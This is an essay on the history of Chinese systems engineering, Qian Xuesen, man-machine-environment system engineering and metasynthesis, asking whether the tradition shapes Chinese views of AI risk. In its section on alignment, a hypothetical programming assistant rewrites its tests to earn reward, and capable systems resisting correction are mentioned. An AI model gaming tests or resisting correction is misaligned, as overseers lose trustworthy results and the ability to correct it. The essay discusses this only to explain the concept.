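# Chinese systems engineering and Chinese thinking on AI safety

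## Background: systems engineering, Qian Xuesen and the problem of AI safety

Systems engineering is the work of designing and managing many interacting parts so that the whole meets its goals over its life. Qian Xuesen (1911–2009) dominates the history of the subject in China. He was a rocket scientist who trained in the United States and led the early Chinese missile programme, and in 1978 he proposed using the programme's methods to plan civilian life. In 1981 engineers from the space programme founded a Chinese branch of the subject, man-machine-environment system engineering (MMESE), which studies how best to combine operator, equipment and working conditions.

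Chinese concern about the risks of artificial intelligence is much more recent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, traces it to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Some Chinese authors now look for the sources of AI risk in people, the machine, the environment and how the three combine (a human-machine-environment framing). In much of the best-known English-language research, the starting question is whether a single AI system has the right goals (an agent-centred framing). The human-machine-environment framing sounds much like the 1981 discipline and uses the same three nouns. Did the engineering tradition shape how Chinese authors think about AI risk, or do the two only share a vocabulary?

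### What systems engineers do

Suppose a team is building a rocket to put a satellite into orbit. The guidance group wants a heavier computer because it steers better. The extra weight requires more fuel, the fuel requires longer tanks, and a longer rocket bends more in flight, which disrupts the steering the computer was meant to improve. Each group has improved its own part but made the rocket worse. A systems engineer tries to find such problems during design, sets a weight limit for each group, and keeps checking the connections between the parts until the rocket flies.

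*SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, from NASA's handbook, counts personnel, processes and procedures among the elements of a system, along with hardware and software, and says that most of the value of the whole comes from how the elements connect. INCOSE's *What is Systems Engineering?*, a primer from the profession's international council, says that a system's properties come partly from its interactions with its environment. So a Chinese paper that treats the human operator as part of the system may just be following the same standard practice as NASA engineers.

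Most of the daily work of systems engineering is making trade-offs between quantities such as cost, performance and safety. NASA's engineers point out that once a design is cost-effective, reducing its risk at the same cost means giving up some performance, and reducing its cost at the same performance means accepting more risk. This work has to start early because the design phase of a typical project accounts for about 15% of the lifetime cost but commits about 75% of it, according to figures that NASA takes from the Defense Acquisition University.

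A second idea, feedback control, runs through all of Qian's work. A feedback system measures its own performance, compares it with the desired performance and corrects itself. Kingsley (1955), in a review of *Automatic Feedback Control System Synthesis*, gives the examples of a house thermostat and a driver keeping a car in its lane. Bissell recounts in *History of Automatic Control* that the classical theory took shape during and just after the Second World War, driven by the need to aim guns better. In the same years, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the general study of control and communication in machines and living things.

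### Qian Xuesen, from Pasadena to the 1978 article

Qian left China in 1935 on a scholarship and, after a short time at MIT, joined the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology. Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics*, a magazine essay on Qian's life and influence, describes how the laboratory received large amounts of military money during the war. Qian worked with von Kármán on a classified forecast of future air warfare and sat on the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. This advisory work may have mattered as much as his rocketry, because it introduced him to operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and other operations. Wang Hongzhe's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics* dates Qian's interest in extending cybernetics to the social sciences from that time.

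In 1950 the FBI visited Qian on suspicion of Communist Party membership. Qian resigned and prepared to go home, but the immigration service, afraid of losing a missile expert to a rival, kept the family in legal limbo for five years. Cut off from secret work, Qian turned to control theory and published *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954. In *钱学森系统工程思想的历史启迪和现实意义*, an official and admiring appraisal, Song and Lü (宋 and 吕, 2025) quote Qian's explanation that China would one day industrialise and would need the newest technology to do it quickly. Their source is a Chinese magazine from 1957, so Qian may have described the motive slightly more neatly in hindsight.

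The book turned Wiener's rather philosophical subject into something an engineer could use. Its purpose was to gather design principles into one discipline and so "exhibit the similarities between different areas of engineering practice", according to the preface (quoted in Zheng 2001, *Qian Xuesen and Engineering Cybernetics*). The same mathematics might then describe an autopilot and a chemical plant. Gao (2014), in *Engineering Cybernetics*, highlights Qian's objection to control theorists' assumption that the engineer knows the properties of the system being controlled. Qian warned that "large unpredictable variations of the system properties may occur". The concern applies fairly well to modern AI, though scholars disagree about whether Qian belongs in the history of AI at all.

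Washington let Qian go in 1955 in exchange for eleven American airmen captured in the Korean War. On the ship home, Qian and the mathematician Xu Guozhi talked about applying operations research to the planned economy, which Qian thought was better suited to it than capitalism. Wang Chunhe (王, 2010), in *从“四人小组”看钱学森对航天工程人才的培养*, a study of how Qian trained engineers, dates Qian's return to 8 October 1955 and a written proposal for a defence aviation industry to 17 February 1956. Qian and Xu also set up China's first operations research group in 1956. A Chinese edition of *Engineering Cybernetics* followed in 1958, and a cybernetics laboratory in 1962. By Wang Hongzhe's account, the laboratory drew a third of its scholars from the sciences, a third from engineering and a third from the social sciences.

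According to a timeline in Science and Technology Daily (2015), Qian helped run the October 1966 test in which a missile carried a live nuclear warhead. That December the leadership decided to create a space technology academy, with Qian as its head, and with it an institute of space medicine. The institute later became the home of astronaut training, and it is the link between Qian's programme and the 1981 discipline. In April 1970 Qian directed the launch of China's first satellite, which weighed 173 kilograms.

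China was poor and had few specialists, so it could not copy American management wholesale, and the programme developed its own method. *系统理论概述* ("An overview of systems theory"), a chapter in a Tsinghua University Press textbook, describes it. The designers start with the user's needs and plan a whole system that meets them within the budget and the time allowed. They divide the system into subsystems only after that, and keep adjusting the subsystems to suit the whole. There are two parallel chains of command, one under a chief designer who settles technical disputes and the other under an administrative commander who controls schedule, money and supplies.

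On 27 September 1978, Qian, Xu and Wang Shouyun published "The technology of organisational management: systems engineering" in the newspaper *Wenhui Bao*. According to Song and Lü, the article mainly distilled lessons from managing the space programme, with American, Japanese and German practice for comparison. In the definitions quoted by the textbook, a system is an organic whole with a particular function, made up of interacting and interdependent parts, and is itself part of a larger system. Systems engineering is the scientific method of organising the planning, research, design, manufacture, testing and use of such a whole, and the article calls it a method for *all* systems.

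That "all" matters because if a system is any set of interacting parts with a function, then a farm, a ministry and a country are systems too, and the method that produced the missile ought to work on them. This programme is better kept separate from engineering cybernetics, though Palladium treats them as the same thing. Engineering cybernetics is a theory of controlling machines, while the systems engineering of 1978 is a way of organising the people who plan, build and use them, and people are harder to model than machines.

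Soon after the article appeared, Song Jian, a missile guidance specialist and Qian's protégé, modelled China's population as a control problem. Song's group put the ideal population at 700 million and concluded that China could reach it only by limiting women to one child each. The one-child policy began in 1980, and in some areas officials forced women to have abortions. Palladium blames the planners' belief that the state had far more control, and far better feedback, than it did. It is harder to say how much the model influenced the leadership, since fears of overpopulation predated it. Qian later treated societies as a separate class of system that needs its own method.

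### AI safety, alignment and the word *anquan*

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment is the narrower task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. For example, a company might train a programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the assistant might learn to rewrite the tests. The assistant would then be very good at earning the reward without doing what the company wanted, even though no component had failed.

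Systems engineers have long had terms for a similar gap. NASA separates verification, which shows that a product meets its written requirements, from validation, which shows that it does what its users need where they will use it. The test-rewriting assistant would pass verification but fail validation. Alignment researchers also worry that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal and resist correction, a problem that doesn't arise with a fuel tank. And alignment alone doesn't make a system safe, because an assistant that does exactly what its user intends is dangerous if that user intends harm.

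English-speaking specialists also usually separate safety (no accidents) from security (no attacks, no threats to the state). Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全), so translators have to choose. A Chinese national standard for chatbots and similar services uses *anquan* twice in its title. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the first as part of "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security" throughout its title and headings, although the passage on public fears mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, all stock references in English for AI *safety*.

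The problem goes beyond translation, because Chinese regulators put both kinds of danger on one list. An earlier standard includes more than 30 "safety risks". CSET notes that some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, would be familiar in any country, while others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system.

The meaning of *anquan* has already caused one dispute. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which its English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read the pledge as a sign of surprising agreement with Western developers about safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to government standards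 that list 31 risks, with violations of the Party's "core socialist values" at the top. This is good evidence of what the regulator means by *anquan*, but weaker evidence of what an engineer at one of those companies means, since a company must satisfy the regulator whatever its researchers privately worry about. It is therefore sensible to ignore the word and look at the harms an author describes.

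### Three tests of influence

Systems vocabulary calls for the same suspicion, because an author can pick it up from the news. Chinese officials commonly call any large job with many parts a "systems engineering project", and the textbook chapter that quotes Qian's definitions opens with a Communist Party congress report and its call to uphold a "systems concept". Before crediting the tradition with a piece of writing on AI risk, one should check whether the people who wrote it trained in the tradition, whether they cite Qian or the 1981 discipline, and whether they apply the tradition's techniques to the problem.

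A hypothetical paper on an AI system that helps run a power station would meet all three criteria if its lead author had a doctorate in MMESE, it cited the discipline's founding work, and it used the discipline's own calculations to compare several arrangements of operator, software and control room before recommending one. The word "system" would not need to appear in the title.

In a hypothetical speech, a city official who studied law calls AI governance "a complex systems engineering project" that requires government, companies and the public to work together. The speech cites no work from the tradition and contains no calculations. Its proposals would be the same without the phrase, so it fails the test, however much it sounds like Qian.

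Real cases will mostly be less clear-cut, and some of the tests are easier to pass than others. Citation is the easiest, because Qian is a national hero and a reference to him in the opening paragraph may be a courtesy. Training gives an author the chance to absorb the tradition, but people don't always keep thinking the way they were trained to. Use of the methods is the most convincing evidence, provided the method is distinctive. A list of trade-offs is weak evidence, because engineers everywhere draw up such lists. The tests can also miss influence, since people can pick up habits of thought at school or work without citing a source. A text that fails all three tests may therefore still have been shaped by the tradition in ways that nobody can document.

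## Man-machine-environment system engineering: what it claims and how it calculates

The test of methods works only if Chinese systems engineering has methods that engineers elsewhere lack. The best place to look for them is man-machine-environment system engineering, which dates from 1981 and has a founder, a list of research areas, a formula for comparing designs and a regular conference.

### A subject from the astronaut institute

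Long Shengzhao, who founded man-machine-environment system engineering, graduated from the Shanghai Science and Technology University in 1965. He later ran the ergonomics laboratory at the Institute of Space Medico-Engineering in Beijing, which came out of Qian's programme. The institute's job was to prepare for human spaceflight, though no Chinese astronaut flew until 2003. It formally opened on 1 April 1968, according to the CIA's *Chinese Space Medical Engineering Research Institute* (1988), a declassified abstract of an article in a Chinese military magazine. In 1981 Long and a colleague, Chen Xin, published an introduction to the field in the institute's own proceedings, and a version appeared in a general science journal in 1985.

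Spacecraft designers can hardly avoid the idea. The crew wear pressure suits in case the cabin leaks. A pressurised glove is stiff and clumsy, so the switches have to be larger and take up more room on the instrument panel.

Almost everything published about the founding comes from Long or from the conference that Long chairs. The evidence for Qian's support is mainly two letters, which Long and Dhillon (2014) print at the front of *Proceedings of the 13th International Conference on Man-Machine-Environment System Engineering*. In the first, dated 22 October 1993, Qian wrote to Long: "You are creating this very important modern science and technology in China!" Publicity for later volumes has "You have created", which is slightly stronger praise. The second letter, from 2001, congratulated the discipline on its twentieth anniversary. In 2010 the discipline's committee declared 22 October,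 the date of the first letter, its Foundation Commemoration Day and scheduled the annual conference around it. Qian clearly approved of the work twelve years after it began, but it is much less clear what Qian did for it in 1981. That could have been anything from reading drafts to offering encouragement.

Outside sources don't add much. The timeline in Science and Technology Daily records the institute's creation but doesn't show who invented what there. Shanghai Maritime University repeats the founding story in its report on the 2019 conference, which it co-organised. Zhang, Song and Dong (2006), in *The Research Development of Man-Machine-Environment System Engineering Technology in the Aircraft Design*, also credit Qian with advocating the subject. They worked at a university in Xi'an that had no obvious part in the founding, but they cite Long's books for their account of the discipline.

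A second group of engineers used almost the same name but had little to do with Long. Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, has a department of human-machine-environment engineering. According to the university's *Department of Human Machine and Environment Engineering* (2011), the department dates from 1959, when it dealt with high-altitude equipment. It could award master's degrees from 1981, the year of Long's paper, and in 1990 it became the first in China to award doctorates in the field. *Newly Developed Human, Machine and Environment Engineering Technology Science*, a review in the university's journal, covers computer simulation of the human-machine-environment system, life support and air conditioning, and none of its seventeen references is to Long.

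The Beihang department had a different name in the 1980s, so it may well have taken the words "human", "machine" and "environment" from Long. But its engineers could evidently do the work without citing Long. A degree in human-machine-environment engineering is therefore weak evidence of training in the discipline Long founded, which makes the test of people harder to apply than it looked.

### Three parts and seven research areas

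The discipline defines "man" as the people at work in the system, such as operators and decision-makers. "Machine" means anything they control, from a hand tool to a computer. "Environment" means the working conditions that people and machines share, such as temperature, noise, vibration and hazardous gases. The goals for any combination of the three are safety, efficiency and economy. *Man-Machine-Environment System Engineering*, the proceedings of the 24th conference, still gives these goals.

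These definitions are narrower than the everyday words suggest. The environment is a place such as a cockpit or a mine shaft, and doesn't include the law, the market or the public. Some practitioners have found this too narrow. Chen Weijiong of Shanghai Maritime University adds management as a fourth part in his model of safety at sea, and engineers who work on networks of weapons count the enemy's forces as part of the environment. Anyone who wants to include the commercial pressure on an AI company would have to extend the scheme in a similar way.

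The definition of "machine" is harder to apply to AI safety, because it covers only objects that people control. An AI system that its operators can no longer control falls outside the definition. The discipline does cover operators who struggle to control a machine, which is fairly common in a cockpit, but its starting assumption is that operators normally have control.

The three parts give seven areas to study: each part alone, each pair, and all three together. For each area, the table gives an example from the 2013 conference and the area's share of the 1,749 papers the conference published between 1993 and 2020.

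| Research area | A paper from 2013 | Share of papers, 1993–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Foot sizes of Chinese male pilots | 28% |
| Machine | Safety tests for electric vehicles | 10% |
| Environment | Background noise in ordinary classrooms | 19%, together with people and machine |
| People and machine | Interactive software for a lunar rover | 19%, together with environment |
| People and environment | Insulation of a sleeping bag | 12% |
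| Machine and environment | Fitness of a piece of equipment for coastal conditions | 3% |
| The whole system | Human reliability in road traffic | 20% |

The remaining 8% of the papers deal with theory and its applications. (The foot sizes are needed to design rudder pedals.) The boundaries between the areas aren't strict. Long and Dhillon file three papers on training for the same five-kilometre armed cross-country run in different areas, one under environment, one under people and environment, and one under the whole system.

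People are by far the most studied part. The whole system comes second with a fifth of the papers, a low share for a field that exists to study the whole. Hardly any papers cover machine and environment. Only two in the 2013 volume did, and one of them was about lubricating a vehicle chassis. Over the years, papers on machines alone have become more common and papers on theory rarer, so the field seems to be growing mainly through applications.

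The field also has a small core of regular contributors and many occasional ones. The 1,749 papers had 989 different first authors, about 70% of whom appeared only once. A core of 43 people wrote 357 of the papers. Ordnance accounted for 103 of those and aerospace for 100, followed by vehicles with 48, while safety management had only 18. The committee for the 2013 conference also included members from officers' academies for air defence and for the Second Artillery, then China's missile force, alongside professors from Tufts University and Nanyang Technological University.

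Tong, Wang and Duo (2010) give a military example of research on the whole system in *Combat effectiveness evaluation of firearms system based on MMESE*. They complain that the usual evaluations of firearms don't reflect how the weapons perform in real operations, and they assess the weapon, the soldier and the surroundings together. This is sensible, and it suits a rifle because the designer knows who will use it and for what, and a commander can state what counts as success. The designer of a general-purpose AI system knows much less about who will use it, for what, and what would count as success.

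### A pilot made of rules

To calculate how a whole system will perform, engineers need numbers for the human part too. Long's best-known technical contribution, a 1982 fuzzy control model of a pilot tracking a target, was a way to get them.

In a standard aviation laboratory task, a target moves across a screen and a pilot moves a stick to keep a marker on it. An engineer would like an equation for calculating the stick's movement from the distance between marker and target. But pilots don't solve equations. If asked what they do, they would probably say that they push hard when the target is far away and nudge when it is close.

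Fuzzy mathematics lets the engineer use that answer almost unchanged, because it allows an error to be large to some degree instead of simply large or not large. Suppose the target is 4 degrees to the right, and the model counts this as "large" to the degree 0.75 and "small" to the degree 0.25. One rule moves the stick through 50% of its travel for a large error, and another moves it through 10% for a small one. The model weights each rule by how well it applies, which gives 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40% of the stick's travel. These numbers are invented, and a realistic model would have more rules, including some for how fast the error is growing.

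*An Experimental Study for a Human Fuzzy Control Model* describes a test of such a model. The experimenters built a simulator, part hardware and part software, and recorded what people did while tracking. Then they put the model in the person's place and judged that it worked well. Zhang and colleagues report that Long's model also proved practicable when researchers fitted its parameters to data.

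Once the pilot is modeled as a set of rules, designers can try out many cockpits on a computer before they build one. They can try out other parts of the system the same way. *The Application of Computer Simulation in Man-Machine-Environmental System* (Yuan, 1995) presents simulations of the pilot's physiology, the conditions inside the cabin and the pilot's working area.

Engineers outside China have built similar models. Gestwa, at the German Aerospace Center, used fuzzy control to model a pilot's behaviour in two flight tasks. *Fuzzy model of a human control operator in a compensatory tracking loop* (1993) describes a model that learns from a real operator and then imitates that operator in real time. Long deserves some credit for building his model eleven years earlier. But the mathematics doesn't depend on any particular view of systems, so a fuzzy model in a later paper isn't evidence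 of Long's influence.

The model also covers only the pilot's manual control. It can reproduce how a pilot keeps a marker on a target, but it cannot represent a pilot who starts to suspect that the target is an airliner. Such judgement matters more for AI safety, because it is usually why people want a human in charge of an AI system.

### What the formula does with safety

Zhang and colleagues explain how the discipline chooses between aircraft designs. They begin by admitting that the three goals conflict, so that no design is likely to be best on all of them. (Their English text has "Security" for the first goal, another result of the double meaning of *anquan*.) The designers define the aircraft's task, collect data from experiments and simulations, and then combine the three goals into a single number:

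Q = W1 × safety + W2 × efficiency + W3 × economy

The weights W1, W2 and W3 express how much each goal matters and add up to 1. The designers plot Q against the characteristics of the pilot, the aircraft and the environment, and look for the best values. They then calculate Q for each candidate design and pick the design with the highest Q.

Suppose two candidate designs are scored from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Design A is very safe but slow and expensive. Design B is less safe but much better on everything else.

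| | Safety | Efficiency | Economy | Q with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Q with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.845 |
| Design B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.830 |

With the first set of weights, B wins comfortably. Its safety score is 0.15 lower than A's, which lowers its Q by 0.075 relative to A's, but its lead of 0.30 on each of the other two goals adds a total of 0.15. With the second set, the safety shortfall lowers B's Q by 0.105 and the two leads add only 0.09, so A wins narrowly. Each design has the same score for efficiency as for economy, so the result depends only on the weight of safety, W1. A's total is 0.60 + 0.35 × W1 and B's is 0.90 − 0.10 × W1. The totals are equal when W1 is two thirds, and A wins when W1 is higher.

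The result depends heavily on who sets the weights and how. Zhang and colleagues would choose them according to the flight situation, the type of aircraft and the state of the nation's finances. Including finances is candid but slightly alarming, because if planners in a lean year cut the weight of safety from 0.7 to 0.6, B beats A by 0.84 to 0.81, although neither aircraft has changed. Some contributors to the conference use the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare the goals two at a time and a calculation turns their comparisons into weights. The process makes the experts' judgement more orderly, but the weights still depend on it.

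If the designers set a floor and reject any aircraft that scores below 0.90 on safety, B is ruled out whatever the weights are. Without a floor, the formula lets high enough scores on other criteria make up for a low safety score. NASA's engineers also trade risk against cost, so this kind of trade-off is not peculiar to China.

Zhang and colleagues don't mention a minimum safety standard, but their paper is a six-page survey, and Chinese aircraft designers presumably have one for ejection seats. The survey does describe a rocket-powered track and other equipment for testing the seats. Most likely, regulations and tests remove the dangerous designs first and the formula ranks the rest, so the minimum standard would exist outside the discipline's own calculation. That arrangement is fine for aircraft, which have had regulators for a long time. But anyone who applied the formula to a technology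 with few settled standards would get the trade-off without the minimum standard. The American engineer Nancy Leveson, by contrast, makes safety constraints part of the method itself.

Another weakness of the procedure is that it can miss interactions between the parts, which is more surprising because the discipline is devoted to them. Zhang and colleagues draw separate graphs of Q for the pilot, the aircraft and the environment, and take the best values from them. This is reliable only if the best value for one part doesn't depend on the others, but it often does. For example, pilots in a cold cockpit wear thick gloves, so the best size for a switch depends on the temperature, and separate graphs could miss that. The final comparison scores each design as a whole, so it should catch some of these cases, but only among the designs that someone has thought to include.

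### How much of it was new

Zhang and colleagues accept that the discipline is closely related to ergonomics and human factors engineering, the established studies of how to fit work and equipment to people. They claim that it covers more and starts from the system as a whole. Long himself ran an ergonomics laboratory, and the contributors to the conference seem fairly relaxed about the distinction. Among 348 keywords from their papers between 2011 and 2020, "ergonomics" appears 41 times, the discipline's own name 37 times and "human factors" 32 times.

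The three nouns were certainly in use before Long's 1981 paper. *Human Factors, Ergonomics, and Human Factors Engineering*, by Licht, Polzella and Boff, collects about 90 definitions of those and related terms, published between 1949 and 1989. In the definitions from before 1980, they counted "machine" 27 times and "environment" 16 times, and safety and efficiency were already among the aims. They didn't sample systematically, so the counts are rough, but they are good enough to show earlier use.

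Chinese ergonomists use the same three parts. Liao and Shen, in *人类工效学* ("Ergonomics"), quote an international definition of ergonomics as the study of people interacting with machines and the environment. Ding (2005), in *人机工程学* ("Man-machine engineering"), a university course, defines the field in nearly the same words. An ordinary ergonomics class could therefore have taught a Chinese engineer to think about people, machines and environments.

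The goals differ more clearly. The definition that Liao and Shen quote lists efficiency, health, safety and comfort. The goals of Long's discipline are safety, efficiency and economy, so it adds cost and has no separate goal for comfort. Licht and colleagues sorted the aims in their definitions into eight kinds, and none is cost, though productivity comes close. Some of the discipline's own engineers also say that economic benefit sets it apart. The addition makes sense for a subject that developed under Qian's systems engineering, where designers learn about the budget early.

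Ergonomists also tend to treat the person as fixed and adapt everything else. Zhang and colleagues' procedure puts the pilot's characteristics on the axis of one of its graphs, next to those of the aircraft and the environment, so designers can ask for a different pilot. The papers on fitness standards and armed running also treat the person as adjustable. The difference is one of degree, because some Western definitions of ergonomics include training and staff selection, and the publicity for Long's conference describes man-machine-environment system engineering as human-centred.

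The most similar Western model is SHEL, an aviation model that Edwards developed in 1972 and Hawkins redrew in 1975. The letters stand for software (here meaning rules and procedures), hardware, environment and liveware (people). Noyes describes a common diagram of it, with a square for the person in the middle and four squares around it for software, hardware, environment and other people. The reference article *ICAO SHELL Model* points out that this kind of diagram leaves out any link that doesn't involve a person, such as the one between hardware and environment.

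Long's discipline includes the link between machine and environment. This is a real advance in principle, since ice on a sensor can bring down an aircraft even when its crew are comfortable, but only 3% of the papers are in this area. SHEL has a separate place for procedures and a link between one person and another, both of which the seven areas lack. These omissions are serious because many accidents involve a bad checklist or a misunderstanding between two pilots.

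The claim to a systems view is harder to judge. *Fundamentals of systems ergonomics* describes ergonomics as above all a systems discipline, concerned with context, interactions and the whole. But this account is more recent and doesn't prove that most ergonomists thought this way in 1981, so Long may have been early in insisting on a systems view.

The novelty lies mostly in the arrangement. Long put three familiar parts on an equal footing, added cost to the goals and built an organisation around the result, with strong support from the space and weapons industries. The individual techniques were either available elsewhere or, like the weighted sum, simple enough for anyone to reinvent. This makes the test of methods hard to pass. A Chinese paper on AI risk that discusses the operator, the software and the control room could have taken those topics from any ergonomics course. The division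 into seven areas would be a better sign of Long's influence, especially if it appeared with the goals of safety, efficiency and economy.

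## Open complex giant systems and human-led synthesis

In 1978, Qian, Xu and Wang had offered systems engineering as a method for all systems, even though nobody can test a country the way an engineer can record a pilot's steering in a simulator. In 1990, Qian in effect withdrew part of that claim. With Yu Jingyuan, from a research institute in the space industry, and Dai Ruwei, who had translated *Engineering Cybernetics* into Chinese, he argued that the largest and most complex systems need their own method. Their paper on "open complex giant systems" appeared in the *Chinese Journal of Nature* (unrelated to the British *Nature*), and an English version followed in 1993.

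### Open, complex and giant

*The Formation of the Concept "Open Complex Giant System"* (2004) traces Qian's idea through his lectures, papers and letters, as its name changed from "giant system" to "complex giant system" and finally to "open complex giant system".

A giant system has a very large number of parts. A complex system has many different kinds of parts, arranged in layers and related in intricate ways. An open system exchanges matter, energy or information with its surroundings.

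"Giant" and "complex" need separate definitions because a system can be one without the other. A bottle of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but they are much alike, so physicists can work out its temperature and pressure from averages. *From Metasynthesis to Emergent Engineering* (Sun, 2026) summarises the 1990 classification, in which the gas is a simple giant system. Averages stop helping when the parts differ in kind, since there is no useful average of a farmer, a bank and a ministry.

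Read literally, the definition of an open complex giant system covers an airliner, even though ordinary systems engineers handle aircraft well. An airliner has many parts of many kinds, in layers (a valve in a pump in a hydraulic system), and it takes in fuel, air and radio messages. It also has enough parts to count as "giant", which Cao (2008), in *Metasynthetic Computing for Solving Open Complex Problems*, sets at "hundreds or even millions" of components. Cao's longer list of features excludes aircraft better. People are an essential part of an open complex giant system, which also involves laws and politics. It may change its own parts and workings at any time, and sometimes nobody knows how many layers it has. An airliner without its crew has none of these features, though the description fits better if the system includes the crew, the airline and air traffic control.

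Cao gives the internet as a typical open complex giant system. Engineers designed its protocols but not what billions of people do with them, and those people react to attempts to manage it. If a search engine changes how it ranks pages, the owners rewrite their pages to suit the new ranking. A society fits the definition even more clearly. Gu, Tang and Niu (2005), in *Metasynthesis System Approach for Solving Social Complex Problems*, call social systems the most complicated of the class, partly because emotion drives them.

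The class is still loosely defined. Qian, Yu and Dai's examples include the human brain, which has no people among its parts, so human involvement can't be a strict requirement. Sun extends the class to large language models, counting a model's "attention heads" (units that relate the words of a text to one another) as the different kinds of parts. Yet Sun also requires the parts to learn from experience, and admits that a model with fixed weights doesn't really do so. The label is more useful as a warning that understanding the parts may not be enough to understand the whole than as a strict category.

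### Why experts, data and models together

The first premise of the 1990 paper is that nobody can understand an open complex giant system by studying its parts separately. For example, if a government wants to raise the price of grain, researchers could interview farmers, shopkeepers and city families one at a time and still miss that a rumour of the rise will empty the shops, because the panic comes from families watching one another. Yu and Gong (1999) repeated the premise in *A New Developing Science Field*.

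Reductionism explains a whole through its parts. Its defenders could fairly object that scientists also study how parts interact, as when an economist models a panic. The premise is stronger as the practical claim that interactions in a society are too numerous and change too quickly for researchers to list them all.

The second premise is that formal models don't suffice either. In Sun's summary, the 1990 paper criticised researchers who mechanically applied game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and system dynamics (the simulation of stocks and flows) to societies, because these methods oversimplify social life and psychology. Song Jian's population model looks like an example of this mistake. Miao Dongsheng, in *系统科学的难题与突破点* ("Hard problems and breakthroughs in systems science"), agrees that the methods of operations research worked well on well-structured problems but largely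 failed on ill-structured ones. Qian and his co-authors were equally critical of the opposite habit of making grand philosophical claims about wholes without facts to support them.

The third premise is that people's knowledge from experience can be useful but imprecise. An official who lived through the last price rise may correctly expect hoarding, but can't say whether the shops need two weeks of extra stock or ten. A computer can calculate the amount, but only if someone includes hoarding in the model. Qian, Yu and Dai therefore proposed combining experts' judgement with data and computation. The abstract of the English version, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Methodology for the Study of Open Complex Giant System*, calls the result "the only feasible alternative" to reductionism.

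That conclusion goes further than the premises support. Two methods that fail separately may still fail when combined, and other researchers were already working on the same kind of problem in other ways. Gu and Tang (2005), in *Meta-synthesis approach to complex system modeling*, mention several Western "soft" methods, such as Peter Checkland's, in which people with different views first work out what the problem is. At the Santa Fe Institute in the United States, researchers simulated many interacting individuals to see what patterns appeared. *System Science and Complexity(Ⅰ)*, a Chinese comparison with the Santa Fe work, treats the combination of people and computers as what distinguishes the Chinese field. The 1990 argument makes that combination reasonable to try, but only results could show that it works better than the alternatives.

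### Metasynthesis, step by step

Qian called the method metasynthesis "from the qualitative to the quantitative". Cao breaks it into eight steps. The organisers define the problem and call in experts from the relevant fields. The experts form a first view from experience and intuition and propose a structure for the problem. They then quantify it piece by piece, build partial models, and, if the group accepts these, join them into a model of the whole system. They run simulations and judge whether the model is reliable. If they are dissatisfied, they return to an earlier step.

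In the grain case (the figures are invented), the ministry plans a 20% price rise and a wage supplement to offset it. The experts start from the hypothesis that a modest supplement will leave families no worse off. The modellers find that the average city family spends 40% of its budget on grain, so its costs will rise by 8%, and they set the supplement at 8% of the family budget. The simulated results look fine. Then a specialist on poverty points out that the poorest families spend 60% on grain, so their costs will rise by 12% and the supplement will leave them short by 4% of their budget. A retail expert asks why the model leaves out hoarding. The modellers split the families by income, add a month of panic buying and run the simulation again. The group is now satisfied and recommends a larger supplement for the poor and extra stock in the shops.

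*Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering*, a Chinese review by Wang, Zheng and Liu (2021), reports that Yu and colleagues combined people's experience with data in studies of price subsidies, pricing and wages.

Most of the individual techniques came from elsewhere. To bring experts to agreement, practitioners use three methods developed by American researchers: the analytic hierarchy process; the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's replies; and the nominal group technique, in which they write down ideas separately before discussing and ranking them. Surveying experts by the Delphi method in a Chinese paper on AI risk is therefore not distinctive of Qian's method. Better evidence that a paper uses his method would be the full loop, in which an expert hypothesis is turned into a computer model and a group of experts sends the model back until they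 accept it.

### The workshop hall

In 1992 Qian proposed a place to do all this, the Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering. It has three parts. The expert system is a group of people (not the computer programs of the same name), the machine system is the computers and their software, and the knowledge system holds data, documents and the recorded experience of others. The hall can be online, as in Cao's version, where the experts log in to a server, argue and call up models to check their ideas.

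Gu and colleagues divide the work into a meeting, a period of separate analysis and a second meeting. They also distinguish between meetings for brainstorming, for studying opinions in depth and for reaching a decision. This is sensible, since people hold back odd ideas when a decision is close.

Chinese institutions designed halls for uses including military strategy, disaster response and water management. Wang and colleagues say the technology of the time and poor understanding of the idea limited their use. In *Some developments in the studies of Meta-Synthesis system approach* (2003), Gu and Tang were more hopeful and expected better networks to remove the earlier difficulties.

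The most prominent trial was a four-year project to build a prototype hall for macroeconomic decisions, which the National Natural Science Foundation of China began in 1999. Li and Zhu (2013), in *Soft OR in China*, a critical history of Chinese operations research, report that it cost five million yuan and involved more than 60 researchers from 14 institutions. According to Gu and Tang, who worked on it, the project's leaders and advisers asked at the outset how to combine conflicting expert opinions and how to build a model for an unfamiliar problem out of existing models.

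In September 2003 the team tested the prototype at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, with specialists from Europe, the United States, Canada and Japan. The task was to estimate China's economic growth given the impact of SARS, the respiratory disease that had spread that year. This was a good choice because the disease was new, so past data offered little help, and its effect on the economy depended on medicine, travel and fear.

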